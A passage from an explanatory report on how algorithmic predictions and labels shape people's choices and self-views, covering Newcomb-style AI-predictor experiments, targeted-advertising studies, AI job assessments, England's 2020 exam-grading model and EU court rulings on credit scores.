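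Taking only Box B earns more on average if p, the probability that the AI predicts correctly, is above two thirds, because 3p is then greater than 4 − 3p. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, people who took only Box B would leave with $2.70 on average and people who took both boxes with $1.30. Someone who reasons causally replies that Box B is already full or empty, so leaving the dollar behind cannot help. Philosophers have argued about this for more than half a century, and an experiment cannot show who is right.

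The evidence that participants reasoned this way is mixed. In the second study, people facing the AI thought its prediction would match their choice about 62 or 63 times in 100. This is just below two thirds, so even an evidential reasoner with the average belief should have taken both boxes. Individual beliefs varied, but people who took one box did not give significantly higher estimates of the AI's accuracy than people who took both.

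Naito and Shirado infer that people who took one box also had more "internal coherence", meaning that they expected to act as they had anticipated. They estimated this from participants' choices with a statistical model rather than measuring it. The estimate was higher with the AI than with the random device, but there was only an 83 per cent probability that the difference was real.

Some participants may have misunderstood the game. One thought the AI would expect her to take the guaranteed dollar, so she chose only Box B. If she was right about the AI, Box B was empty and her choice paid nothing. Others explained the evidential argument clearly. One wrote that if the AI was highly accurate, the only way to earn the most was to commit fully to Box B. All had passed a comprehension check, but the share who took one box probably still reflects some confusion as well as faith in the AI.

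For the same reason, the choice is hard to call automation bias. Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, so they had little evidence to weigh its prediction against. The AI did not actually analyse anyone. In the first study, it always "predicted" that the participant would take only Box B.

### Whether the prediction fulfilled itself over five rounds

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. For 100 of them, the AI always predicted they would choose one box, so Box B always contained $3. For the other 101, it always predicted they would choose both, so Box B was always empty. The participants did not know that the predictions were fixed.

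The share of choices that matched the AI's prediction rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the rise came from the group with the empty box, where the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6 per cent. In the other group, that share did not change significantly, and the totals imply it was still about half in the last round.

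A simpler explanation is that people learned which choice earned more. When Box B is always empty, taking it alone earns nothing and taking both boxes earns $1. Someone who had never heard of a prediction would soon learn to take both. When Box B is always full, people earn $3 or $4 and have less reason to change. If people had been drawn to match the prediction itself, more of this second group should have switched to taking one box over time.

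To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group whose second box was always empty for reasons unrelated to any prediction. They left out a random device because its output cannot reflect a lasting expectation about a person. That is reasonable, but a box that is always empty isn't random, and including such a group would have shown how much of the change came from learning.

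The result may still be self-fulfilling in a broader sense. Biggs includes cases in which a belief comes true because it changes what another person stands to gain or lose, whether or not that person accepts the belief. For example, police who expect violence and attack a peaceful crowd may provoke people to fight back. Here, the box was empty because of the prediction, and that led people to take both boxes. This can happen even if no one sees the AI as an authority.

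Naito and Shirado also point out that the 30.6 per cent who still took only Box B in the last round is twice the 15.3 per cent in the second study's random condition. They conclude that the AI's influence persisted through five failed predictions in a row. However, only people who took one box in every round saw the AI's predictions fail five times, and the random group had played just once. Repetition also gives people a reason to take one box, because a participant who thinks the AI learns from her past choices may sensibly give up $1 now in the hope of finding $3 later.

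Participants' average belief in the AI's accuracy remained stable at about 58 per cent, but according to the paper's regression, belief rose by about 1 percentage point per round among people with the empty box and fell by about 1.3 points among the others. So the people whose choices increasingly matched the prediction came to see the AI as slightly more accurate, although it had given everyone in their group the same prediction.

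## Algorithmic labels and people's picture of themselves

People can act on a prediction without believing it. The borrowers in the investment game returned less after an unfavourable prediction, but apparently not because it changed how they saw themselves. Research on advertising tests belief more directly, by having people describe themselves after an algorithm has supposedly worked out what they are like.

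### One advertisement with different explanations

Behavioural targeting means choosing a person's advertisements based on what she has searched for, clicked on and bought. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, argue that such an advertisement can act as a label, because someone who knows why she received it can infer what the advertiser thinks of her.

In their first experiment, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers falsely told some students that their browsing had determined the advertisement and others that their age and gender had, and gave the rest no explanation.

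PsyPost's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students in the browsing group were more likely to say the advertisement suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food. Their interest in buying a voucher for the restaurant averaged 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.39 in the age-and-gender group and 3.56 in the group with no explanation, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*.

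In the second experiment, 197 people saw an advertisement for a luxury watch. Those who thought it was targeted at them rated their own sophistication at 5.15 on average, compared with 4.36 for those who thought it was not. A group that the researchers had prompted to think about sophistication beforehand averaged 4.54, so thinking about sophistication does not explain the difference.

In the third, people who thought an advertisement for an environmentally friendly speaker was targeted at them scored 4.71 on a questionnaire about green habits, compared with 4.44 for people who saw it as untargeted. They were also more interested in donating to an environmental charity. The university's press release, which PsyPost reprinted, made the stronger claim that they were more likely to donate, but the researchers' own article in The Conversation, *Online ads know who you are but can they change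 you too*, mentions only greater interest.

### When a label is plausible

People do not accept every label. In the fourth experiment, 269 adults said how interested they were in outdoor pursuits, saw an advertisement for hot chocolate with an outdoor or an indoor theme, and then rated how outdoorsy they were. Among people with little interest in the outdoors, a supposedly targeted outdoor advertisement had no effect on this rating. The indoor advertisement, which suited them, had a large effect, with an average rating of 2.23 among those who thought it was targeted and 3.71 among those who did not.

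This gap of about 1.5 points is larger than the gaps for the watch (0.8) and the speaker (0.3). It suggests that a label mostly pushes people further in a direction they already lean, whether up or down.

Changing one's self-description in this way can be reasonable. Suppose Leila thinks there is an even chance that her tastes are more sophisticated than most people's. She believes the advertiser picks out 60 per cent of such people and 20 per cent of everyone else. Receiving the advertisement should then triple her odds:

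new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.2)

Leila's odds rise from 1 to 3, so she should now be 75 per cent sure. But the advertiser has seen only her own browsing. If she had already taken that into account, she is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. She learns something new only if the advertiser knows what people with similar browsing turned out to like.

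The participants could not know that the label carried no information. The experiments therefore show that people adopt a label they believe an algorithm has inferred, but not that they give it too much weight.

### Unflattering labels and bogus tests

*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) tested a less welcome label than "sophisticated" or "green" in an experiment with 120 people. Participants supplied their Instagram data, and most then saw an advertisement for a fitness app. Some believed the advertisement was personalised for them, and others believed it was not. One version of the caption implied that the viewer exercised regularly, while the other told the viewer to "put the chips down and get off the couch".

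The thesis is inconsistent about the result. Its abstract reports "some support" for the idea that an unfavourable advertisement can temporarily change how people see themselves, but a footnote suggests that "the lack of an effect" may be because people didn't find it very plausible that an algorithm could infer their fitness from Instagram. In a pilot test, 104 people rated how likely this was, and the average was 4.52 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect, because it had five groups of only about 24 people.

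Petro also cites earlier research in which people accepted praise more readily than criticism, although people with low self-esteem may accept criticism because it matches what they already think of themselves. She found no evidence in her own experiment that self-esteem made a difference. It is unclear whether people adopt an algorithm's unflattering labels as readily as its flattering ones, which matters for anyone with a poor risk score.

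Labels that don't come from an algorithm can also have this effect. The New Republic describes a 2002 Japanese study in which people took bogus personality tests they believed were real. Those told they were extroverted, for example, tended to believe it and act accordingly. Petro describes two later studies in which people presented themselves online as having a certain trait and then received feedback that confirmed it. Their view of themselves shifted whether the feedback came from a person or a computer.

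### Personalised feeds as mirrors

Personalised feeds rarely show users a label, so users have to infer one from what they see. Researchers who study TikTok users have proposed the term "algorithmic crystal" for a feed in which people see many changing sides of themselves, and "algorithmized self" for a self that people build by interacting with their feed more than with their friends.

How much recommendations affect users' picture of themselves seems to depend on why users think they received them. In a 2018 study by French, which Petro summarises, women received career recommendations based on their Facebook data. The recommendations changed how the women saw themselves, and the change was larger among those who attributed them to their own interests and values than among those who attributed them to chance, advertisers or other users. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI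 in the workplace, lists confidence and leadership skills among the self-perceptions that personalised recommendations can shape.

People sometimes accept an algorithm's view of them even when it doesn't match their own. Petro describes interviews by Eslami and others (2018) in which many participants who saw wrong interests in their advertising profiles tried to justify them. Participants were also satisfied with wrong interests they would have been proud to have. Hautea and others (2020) found that people often assumed an inference reflected something they had done online, even when they could not remember doing it.

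These interviews make it less reassuring that a label must be plausible to have an effect. Someone who sees "interested in sailing" in her profile may decide that she must have watched a video about boats. She has then made the label plausible herself, with no evidence except the label.

Other users try to retrain the feed. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports interviews with 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, two Chinese social media apps. Besides using the apps' feedback tools, they deliberately changed their ordinary behaviour to influence what they would see next, particularly to get more varied or more relevant content. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants behaved significantly differently depending on what they were told about how an algorithm worked and whether it would personalise their recommendations.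 In a survey afterwards, participants said that on the platforms they normally used, they sometimes tried to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it.

Retraining gives users some control over the feed, but it also makes the feed a less accurate picture of them. A man who lingers over cooking videos because he would like to become a cook will get more of them. If he later takes his feed as proof that he is a keen cook, he is mistaking his own instruction to the feed for evidence about himself.

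### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

Job applicants also adapt to what they think an algorithm selects for, but this need not change what they believe about themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human to.

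The third study is the most informative because it included people who expected no assessment. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. At least four days later, 1,138 of them described themselves again to an AI or human assessor, assigned at random. Those who switched from a human to an AI described themselves as more analytical than before, and those who switched the other way described themselves as less so.

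If people had come to believe what they told the AI, we would expect them to have told the human the same thing. The reversal therefore suggests they were mostly trying to control how they came across.

In other studies, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Their answers helped determine whether they could join a pool of paid research participants, so they had a reason to make a good impression. Goergen and colleagues added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, giving a total between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom). In one study of 2,370 people, the median was 19 with an AI assessor and 20 with a human. It was 21 among people who had first written down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. A short writing exercise about the assessor is unlikely to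 have changed their personalities, so this result also suggests that people adjusted how they presented themselves.

The change could still affect who gets a job. If an employer had required a score above 6 in the third study, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them might have answered differently a second time anyway. When people learned that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

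Evidence from real applicants is weaker. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two otherwise identical jobs. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human, averaging 4.41 compared with 4.02 on a scale from intuitive to analytical. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

People can also come to believe the image they present. Petro describes experiments in which people's self-views moved towards how they had presented themselves, especially if they expected an audience. In one, people who prepared for an interview changed their self-view only if they thought the interview would take place. An applicant who repeatedly tells AI assessors that she relies on logic may eventually believe it. Goergen and colleagues did not test this. Doing so would require asking people to describe themselves in private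 afterwards.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for a process in which people change in response to how others classify them, and the classification then has to change to keep up with them. This does not happen with objects such as quarks, which do not change because physicists classify them. One of Hacking's main examples of the effect was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis became better known, patients learned how people with it were supposed to behave, their symptoms changed, and doctors revised their description of the disorder.

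A looping effect changes the category itself, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction can come true without changing it. Suppose applicants learn that an employer's AI favours analytical people. Soon nearly everyone claims to be analytical, so the claim no longer helps to identify good employees, and the employer has to redefine what it is looking for. This loop can happen even if applicants change only how they present themselves, but Hacking was also interested in how a category changes people's experience of themselves.

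Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, describes how a feed might shape her picture of herself. TikTok's algorithm detects that she has watched more pottery videos and shows her more of them, until a passing interest becomes part of who she thinks she is. Osler calls the worry that algorithms shape people's stories about themselves too rigidly "narrative railroading".

The advertising experiments support one part of such a loop, the part where a label changes how people see themselves and what they want to buy. They do not show that people's later behaviour changes the label.

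### Evidence about oneself, or a substitute for self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether people should learn about themselves from algorithms. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendations can help, because people have never known themselves by introspection alone. For example, a mother might ask a son who wants to treat cancer patients how he would feel about giving them bad news several times a month. Her question may reveal something he had not considered. Brown thinks an algorithm's recommendation can likewise prompt someone to question who she is.

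What a recommendation is evidence of depends on how the algorithm ranks content. Brown quotes a simplified formula for the value of a post, which includes these terms:

value = Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × expected viewing time

Pr is the predicted probability of each action. The full formula also subtracts points for things like clickbait. None of these terms measures whether the user is glad to be someone who watches such posts. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. If she spends her evenings reading about court cases, her feed will fill up with law. The feed may predict her next click correctly but mislead her about the life she would choose.

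Osler is more worried that people will stop asking questions. She cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that a clear, quantified answer can make people feel they understand something, so they stop inquiring. Spotify, for example, assigns users a "listening personality" such as "The Connoisseur". Osler also warns of "narrative deference" to chatbots that help people tell their own life stories. A person may then accept a story, even an accurate one, without working it out for herself.

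Osler does not reject these tools, however. She discusses the example of a mood tracker that reminds someone with depression that their earlier low periods ended after a few weeks. Here the record may be more reliable than the person's own view, and deferring to it could help them.

Both philosophers accept that an algorithm's output can be used as evidence. They differ mainly in how confident they are that people will treat it that way. The experiments give both views some support. People rejected an outdoor label that did not suit them, but they adopted labels such as "sophisticated" without knowing which parts of their browsing the labels were supposedly based on.

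Brown proposes making recommendations explainable and giving users control over them. An explanation helps if it lets a user check the inference. Someone who is told "You looked at three luxury hotels" can easily dismiss the inference if she was booking a trip for her employer. But in experiments by Summers and colleagues, "based on your browsing" was enough to make the label effective. The New Republic suggests that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" button could either help users dismiss a bad inference or make them take the company's view of them more seriously.

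### Brief exposure and lasting change

These experiments involved very little exposure. Summers and colleagues measured the effect of a single advertisement, which participants in the first study saw after ten minutes online. Petro's participants also saw their advertisements only briefly, and she studied how they viewed themselves at that moment, expecting any change to be temporary. Participants in the studies by Goergen and colleagues faced one assessment, or two at least four days apart.

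The interviews were with people who had used personalised platforms in daily life, but they rely on memory and have no comparison group. A woman who says her feed helped her discover an interest in pottery may be right, or she may have taken up pottery before it appeared in her feed.

Small effects could add up over years of similar recommendations, or people could get used to the recommendations and stop noticing them. An experiment lasting several months could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers would randomly vary what people's feeds implied about them and regularly ask them to describe themselves in private, with no assessor to impress. Goergen and colleagues also recommend research on the long-term consequences of AI assessment for people's lives and psychological well-being.

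## England's exam grades in 2020, a forecast overturned by protest

In August 2020, a statistical model graded students in England for exams they had not sat. It lowered 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that students usually take at 18 and that universities use to choose applicants. The government abandoned the model four days after students received their results.

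### Why grades had to be estimated

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of coronavirus. Students still needed grades to move on to university or work. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that schools submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, along with a ranking of their students in that subject. Ofqual had reason to trust the ranks more, because a teacher who predicts every grade one too high still puts the students in the right order. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third were too high and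 a sixth were too low, but the predictions correlated strongly with real results (0.76 to 0.85).

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. That is understandable for any one student, but in a real exam some students have a bad day. This table shows the share of A-level entries at each grade or better:

| | A* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
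| Exam results, 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| Model's grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% |

### How the model worked

The model forecast how many of each grade a school would achieve in a subject, and then distributed those grades by rank. For A-levels it had five main steps:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
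2. Use national data to work out what results those past students should have achieved, given their GCSEs (the exams students take at 16). Do the same for this year's students.
3. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two.
4. Give out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order.
5. Shift the grade boundaries across the country to bring each subject's results into line with a national prediction.

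The third step uses this formula for each grade:

forecast share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who achieved that grade or better, p is the share expected to do so based on their GCSEs, and q is the same expected share for this year's students. The factor r is the proportion of students with available GCSE records, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower. The formula does not use the teachers' grades.

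Suppose Aisha is the best of 20 students taking A-level physics at a school with weak past results. Her teacher expects her to get an A*, but none of the 60 students the school entered over the previous three years got that grade. This year's students have better GCSE grades than those earlier students, and 16 of the 20 have GCSE records, so r is 0.8.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Expected of past students (p) | Expected this year (q) | Forecast | Students out of 20 |
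|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.6% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 8% | 13% | 9% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 27% | 37% | 28% | 6 |
| C | 50% | 58% | 68% | 58% | 12 |
| D | 80% | 84% | 89% | 84% | 17 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 97% | 95.8% | 19 |

For grade A, the forecast is 5 + 0.8 × (13 − 8) = 9 per cent, or 1.8 students, which rounds to two. Aisha and the student ranked second get an A, and nobody gets an A*. The student ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected the whole class to pass.

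Aisha's own GCSE results can have little effect on her grade. In an example from Ofqual's report, 36 per cent of students in the top tenth by GCSE results achieved an A*. If Aisha is in that tenth, she adds 36 / 16 = 2.3 percentage points to the class's expected share of A*s, and r reduces this to 1.8. But one student is 5 per cent of the class, so the forecast must reach 2.5 per cent to round up to one A*. She would be marked down unless the national boundaries then moved in her favour. She would probably have received an A* with the same GCSEs and rank at a school where a tenth of past students had achieved one.

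### The exception for small classes

A few past students are a poor guide to a few new ones, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by combining this year's entry with the total from past years:

size = 2 × this year × past years / (this year + past years)

When the size was below 5, students kept their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the school's results combined the teachers' grades with the model's forecast, and above 15 only the forecast counted. For a school that entered the same number of students every year, the size was 1.5 times that number. A class of three would therefore have kept its teachers' grades, while those grades would not have counted for a class of ten.

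Because teachers' grades were generous, this exception favoured subjects with small classes. The share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin, but only 0.5 points above it in psychology. Ofqual could have marked larger classes down to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them.

Private schools' share of A grades or better rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of the difference. Private schools also started from a much higher level, and their proportional increase (11 per cent) was similar to that of comprehensives (10 per cent). Colleges had a stronger complaint than comprehensives, because their proportional increase was only 1.5 per cent.

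### What the accuracy figures meant

Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, its prediction was within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of students, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants in the subject. This is a loose standard, because if Aisha would have achieved an A*, her A counts as accurate even though it could lose her a university place. The test also assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly.

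The model lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000 of 718,276. Most fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. The model left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised just over 2 per cent.

A lowered grade could still be accurate, since teachers had been too optimistic overall. The small number of increases is more worrying, because if a sixth of teachers' predictions are usually too low, an accurate model should have raised more than 2 per cent of them. Either teachers were unusually generous in 2020, or the model missed many of the students whom teachers had underestimated.

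Ofqual found no evidence that the model was biased against particular social groups. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reports that adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall. At A and A* the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students, and at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones. But a model that is fair to each group on average can still be unfair to students like Aisha, who perform much better than their school's past students.

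### Four days from publication to withdrawal

At first, only schools could appeal, on grounds such as an error in the data or evidence that past students were unlike this year's. Shortly before results day, Williamson announced that students could also rely on their mock exam marks. Students unhappy with a grade could sit the real exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year.

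Students received their A-level results on 13 August, and the regulator, Ofqual, published its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) the same day. Parents, schools and students reacted angrily, and students demonstrated in London. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours.

A government guidance page, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), dates the decision to use teachers' grades to 17 August. Ofqual's *Background information for annual qualifications market report* explains that students ultimately received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The same rule applied to GCSE students, whose results came out on 20 August.

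Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) write in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, an official study of the differences between the two sets of grades, that the model's grades "did not command public confidence". That doesn't mean the grades were inaccurate, and nobody could have measured their accuracy in four days.

### What made the forecast contestable

Unlike defendants in Kentucky, who had only one risk level, students could compare the model's grades with grades from their schools. They usually knew what their teachers had predicted for their university applications, and schools had also submitted a grade for every student. Ofqual's report showed how many of the submitted grades the model had lowered.

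The teachers' grades also gave the government a replacement it could use immediately. Without them, it would have had to build another model or hold exams during a pandemic, and protesters would have had no simple alternative to demand.

Aisha would have had a weak case by herself. She could not prove she would have earned an A*, because there was no exam, and the model had already taken account of her place at the top of the class. But the model lowered grades across the country on the same morning, so students with the same complaint quickly found each other. Together they could point out that the best students at schools with weak past results had little chance of a top grade, a pattern they could not have seen in one student's results.

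The protesters also knew to blame Williamson, who had ordered the standardisation in March and was answerable to Parliament for its consequences. Scotland's government had set a precedent a few days earlier by restoring teachers' grades after a similar row. People with low credit scores usually have to object alone, so the legal right to contest a score matters more to them.

Appeals changed far fewer grades than the protest did. The official statistics, *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*, show that 1,755 GCSE appeals led to a new grade in summer 2020, out of about 4.8 million entries. This is not an equal comparison, because the reversal had already removed most students' reason to appeal.

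### Ofqual's defence and the grades that replaced the model's

Ofqual's main argument for the model was fairness between schools. Teachers had received written guidance but no common training, and Ofqual saw that some schools were more optimistic than others. Suppose two schools have equally good students, but one predicts how they would do on a good day and the other on an average day. If the teachers' grades stand, students at the second school lose university places because their teachers predicted more cautiously. In a normal year, exam boards adjust teachers' coursework marks to prevent this.

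The other argument was fairness between years. Because every student kept the higher of two grades, the share of A-level entries awarded an A or better must have been at least 37.7 per cent, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019. Between 2018 and 2019, the share had changed by about 1 percentage point. An employer comparing applicants from 2019 and 2020 could easily mistake this grade inflation for a difference in ability.

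Ofqual also argued that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, in which two examiners may give the same script different grades. But a student who suspects a marking error can ask for her script to be checked again. In 2020 there was no exam script to check, and the model's errors were likely to affect most the students who differed from their school's previous students.

The protest is therefore hard to classify as algorithm aversion. The model's grades matched past national results much better than the teachers' did, but nobody knows which grades were closer to what individual students would have achieved. A student could also reasonably object to a grade that depended on other people's exams, even if the method was accurate on average.

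The reversal helped Aisha, but it raised every grade that the model had lowered, including those where the teacher had been too generous. Checking each case would have been more precise, but hundreds of thousands of grades were in dispute and university courses were about to begin.

### The inquiry and the lessons officials drew

Ministers had some warning. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reports evidence given to the public inquiry into the pandemic in October 2025. Sir Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, said he had told Williamson that accurate modelling was impossible and would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. According to Coles, Williamson replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson said he did not recall this, but acknowledged "groupthink" about using a standardised system. The BBC reports that Boris Johnson, then prime minister,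 told the inquiry the algorithm had not worked. These accounts came five years later from people with reputations to protect, so they are better evidence that officials discussed the problem than of exactly what anyone said.

The Royal Statistical Society blamed a lack of transparency for distress among students and asked for an independent review, according to AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020). Ofqual had received over 12,500 responses to its first public consultation, but it published the detailed report on the model only on results day, when students received their grades.

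The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the models used in all four nations of the United Kingdom. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the regulator worries that public bodies have become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash. Avoiding models would be a mistake where they could improve decisions. Ofqual might have found the problem of strong students at weak schools earlier if it had shown schools their provisional results in July and let them challenge individual cases, although schools would also have had an incentive to challenge every lowered grade.

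## The SCHUFA credit score and the legal right to contest

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom court documents call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, which Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) describes as Germany's dominant provider of consumer credit ratings. In October 2018, she complained about her credit score to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in December 2023 that a score can itself be a decision, even if a bank formally grants or refuses the loan.

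### From the refused loan to the court

SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. The CJEU's judgment in *Case C-634/21* (2023) explains that OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

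The Hesse authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The CJEU had never interpreted this article before (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023).

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to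 intervene.

SCHUFA's argument would have left OQ without this protection. If a bank employee reviewed each application, the bank's decision would not be solely automated. SCHUFA's score would be automated, but it would not be a decision.

### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

The CJEU went through the three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculation of how likely someone is to meet her payments.
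2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that if a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

When the score itself counts as the decision, that decision is automated even if a bank employee looks at the application afterwards. The employee's actions matter only for the third condition, because they determine how much the score affects the applicant. The Court held that a score falls under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

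The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's right under the GDPR to an explanation of automated decisions. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not provide one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling permits credit scoring "only under certain conditions", according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). Bloomberg Law reported that the GDPR prohibits businesses from giving SCHUFA's scores "a determining role", but this leaves out the exceptions. In Germany, much depends on a national law that regulates how companies may use scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this law was a valid basis for creating them, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

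### How reliance on a score became a legal question

*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article from the French data protection authority's research laboratory, connects the judgment to automation bias, which the judgment itself does not mention. Barot writes that bank employees never contested the score, and that the Court therefore found their involvement not meaningful. The judgment contains neither finding. The Court relied on what usually happens to applicants with low scores and did not examine how bank employees reach their decisions.

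An employee may refuse nearly everyone with a low score because the score is accurate, because the bank's rules require it, or because she gives the score more weight than the evidence warrants. The Court's test treats these cases alike, so the ruling does not show that anyone at the bank was biased. But it does give automation bias a legal consequence, because the score can become a decision under Article 22 if employees defer to it even after the bank tells them to decide for themselves.

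How closely a bank appears to follow the score also depends on which applicants one counts. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 97 of these, and it also refuses 270 of the other 900 because of their income or existing debts. Counting all applicants, the bank departs from the score in 273 cases (the 3 low scorers it accepts and the 270 others it refuses), or 27 per cent, which suggests independent judgement. Counting only applicants with low scores, it departs from the score in 3 per cent of cases.

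The Court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. A bank that refused 60 of the 100 applicants would be a harder case. A bank could also appear to rely less on scores by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, which would help those few but wouldn't improve its decisions.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer could meet this standard and still follow the score almost every time. After the SCHUFA ruling, the reviewer's authority to disagree may not be enough to take the score outside Article 22.

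Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. By contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons whether a person or a program made the decision, so they do not have to show how much the lender relied on a score.

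### What explanation a scored person is owed

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile operator that refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer called CK. It did so because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The information the company then sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. The company explained only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

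An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had to explain more or properly justify its refusal. The city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had given CK nothing further. She went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to say what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

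Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention an explanation, but another article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of how the company actually used the person's data to reach the result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

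The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the company's actual assessment differed from the one it sent her, the company would have to explain the difference.

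An explanation of this kind can be true without being much use. Suppose a company calculates scores with this formula and requires at least 55 points:

score = 50 + 4 × years at current address − 15 × unpaid bills

Mara has lived at her address for three years and has one unpaid bill on record, so she scores 50 + 12 − 15 = 47. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed either after five years at her address (55 points) or without the unpaid bill (62 points). If the bill belongs to the previous tenant, only the second explanation helps her contest the refusal, since the first just suggests waiting two years.

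The Court did not specify which changes a company has to describe. But it required the explanation to let people understand which of their data the company used, so Mara should at least learn that an unpaid bill counted against her. She can then use her general right of access to check whether the record is correct.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

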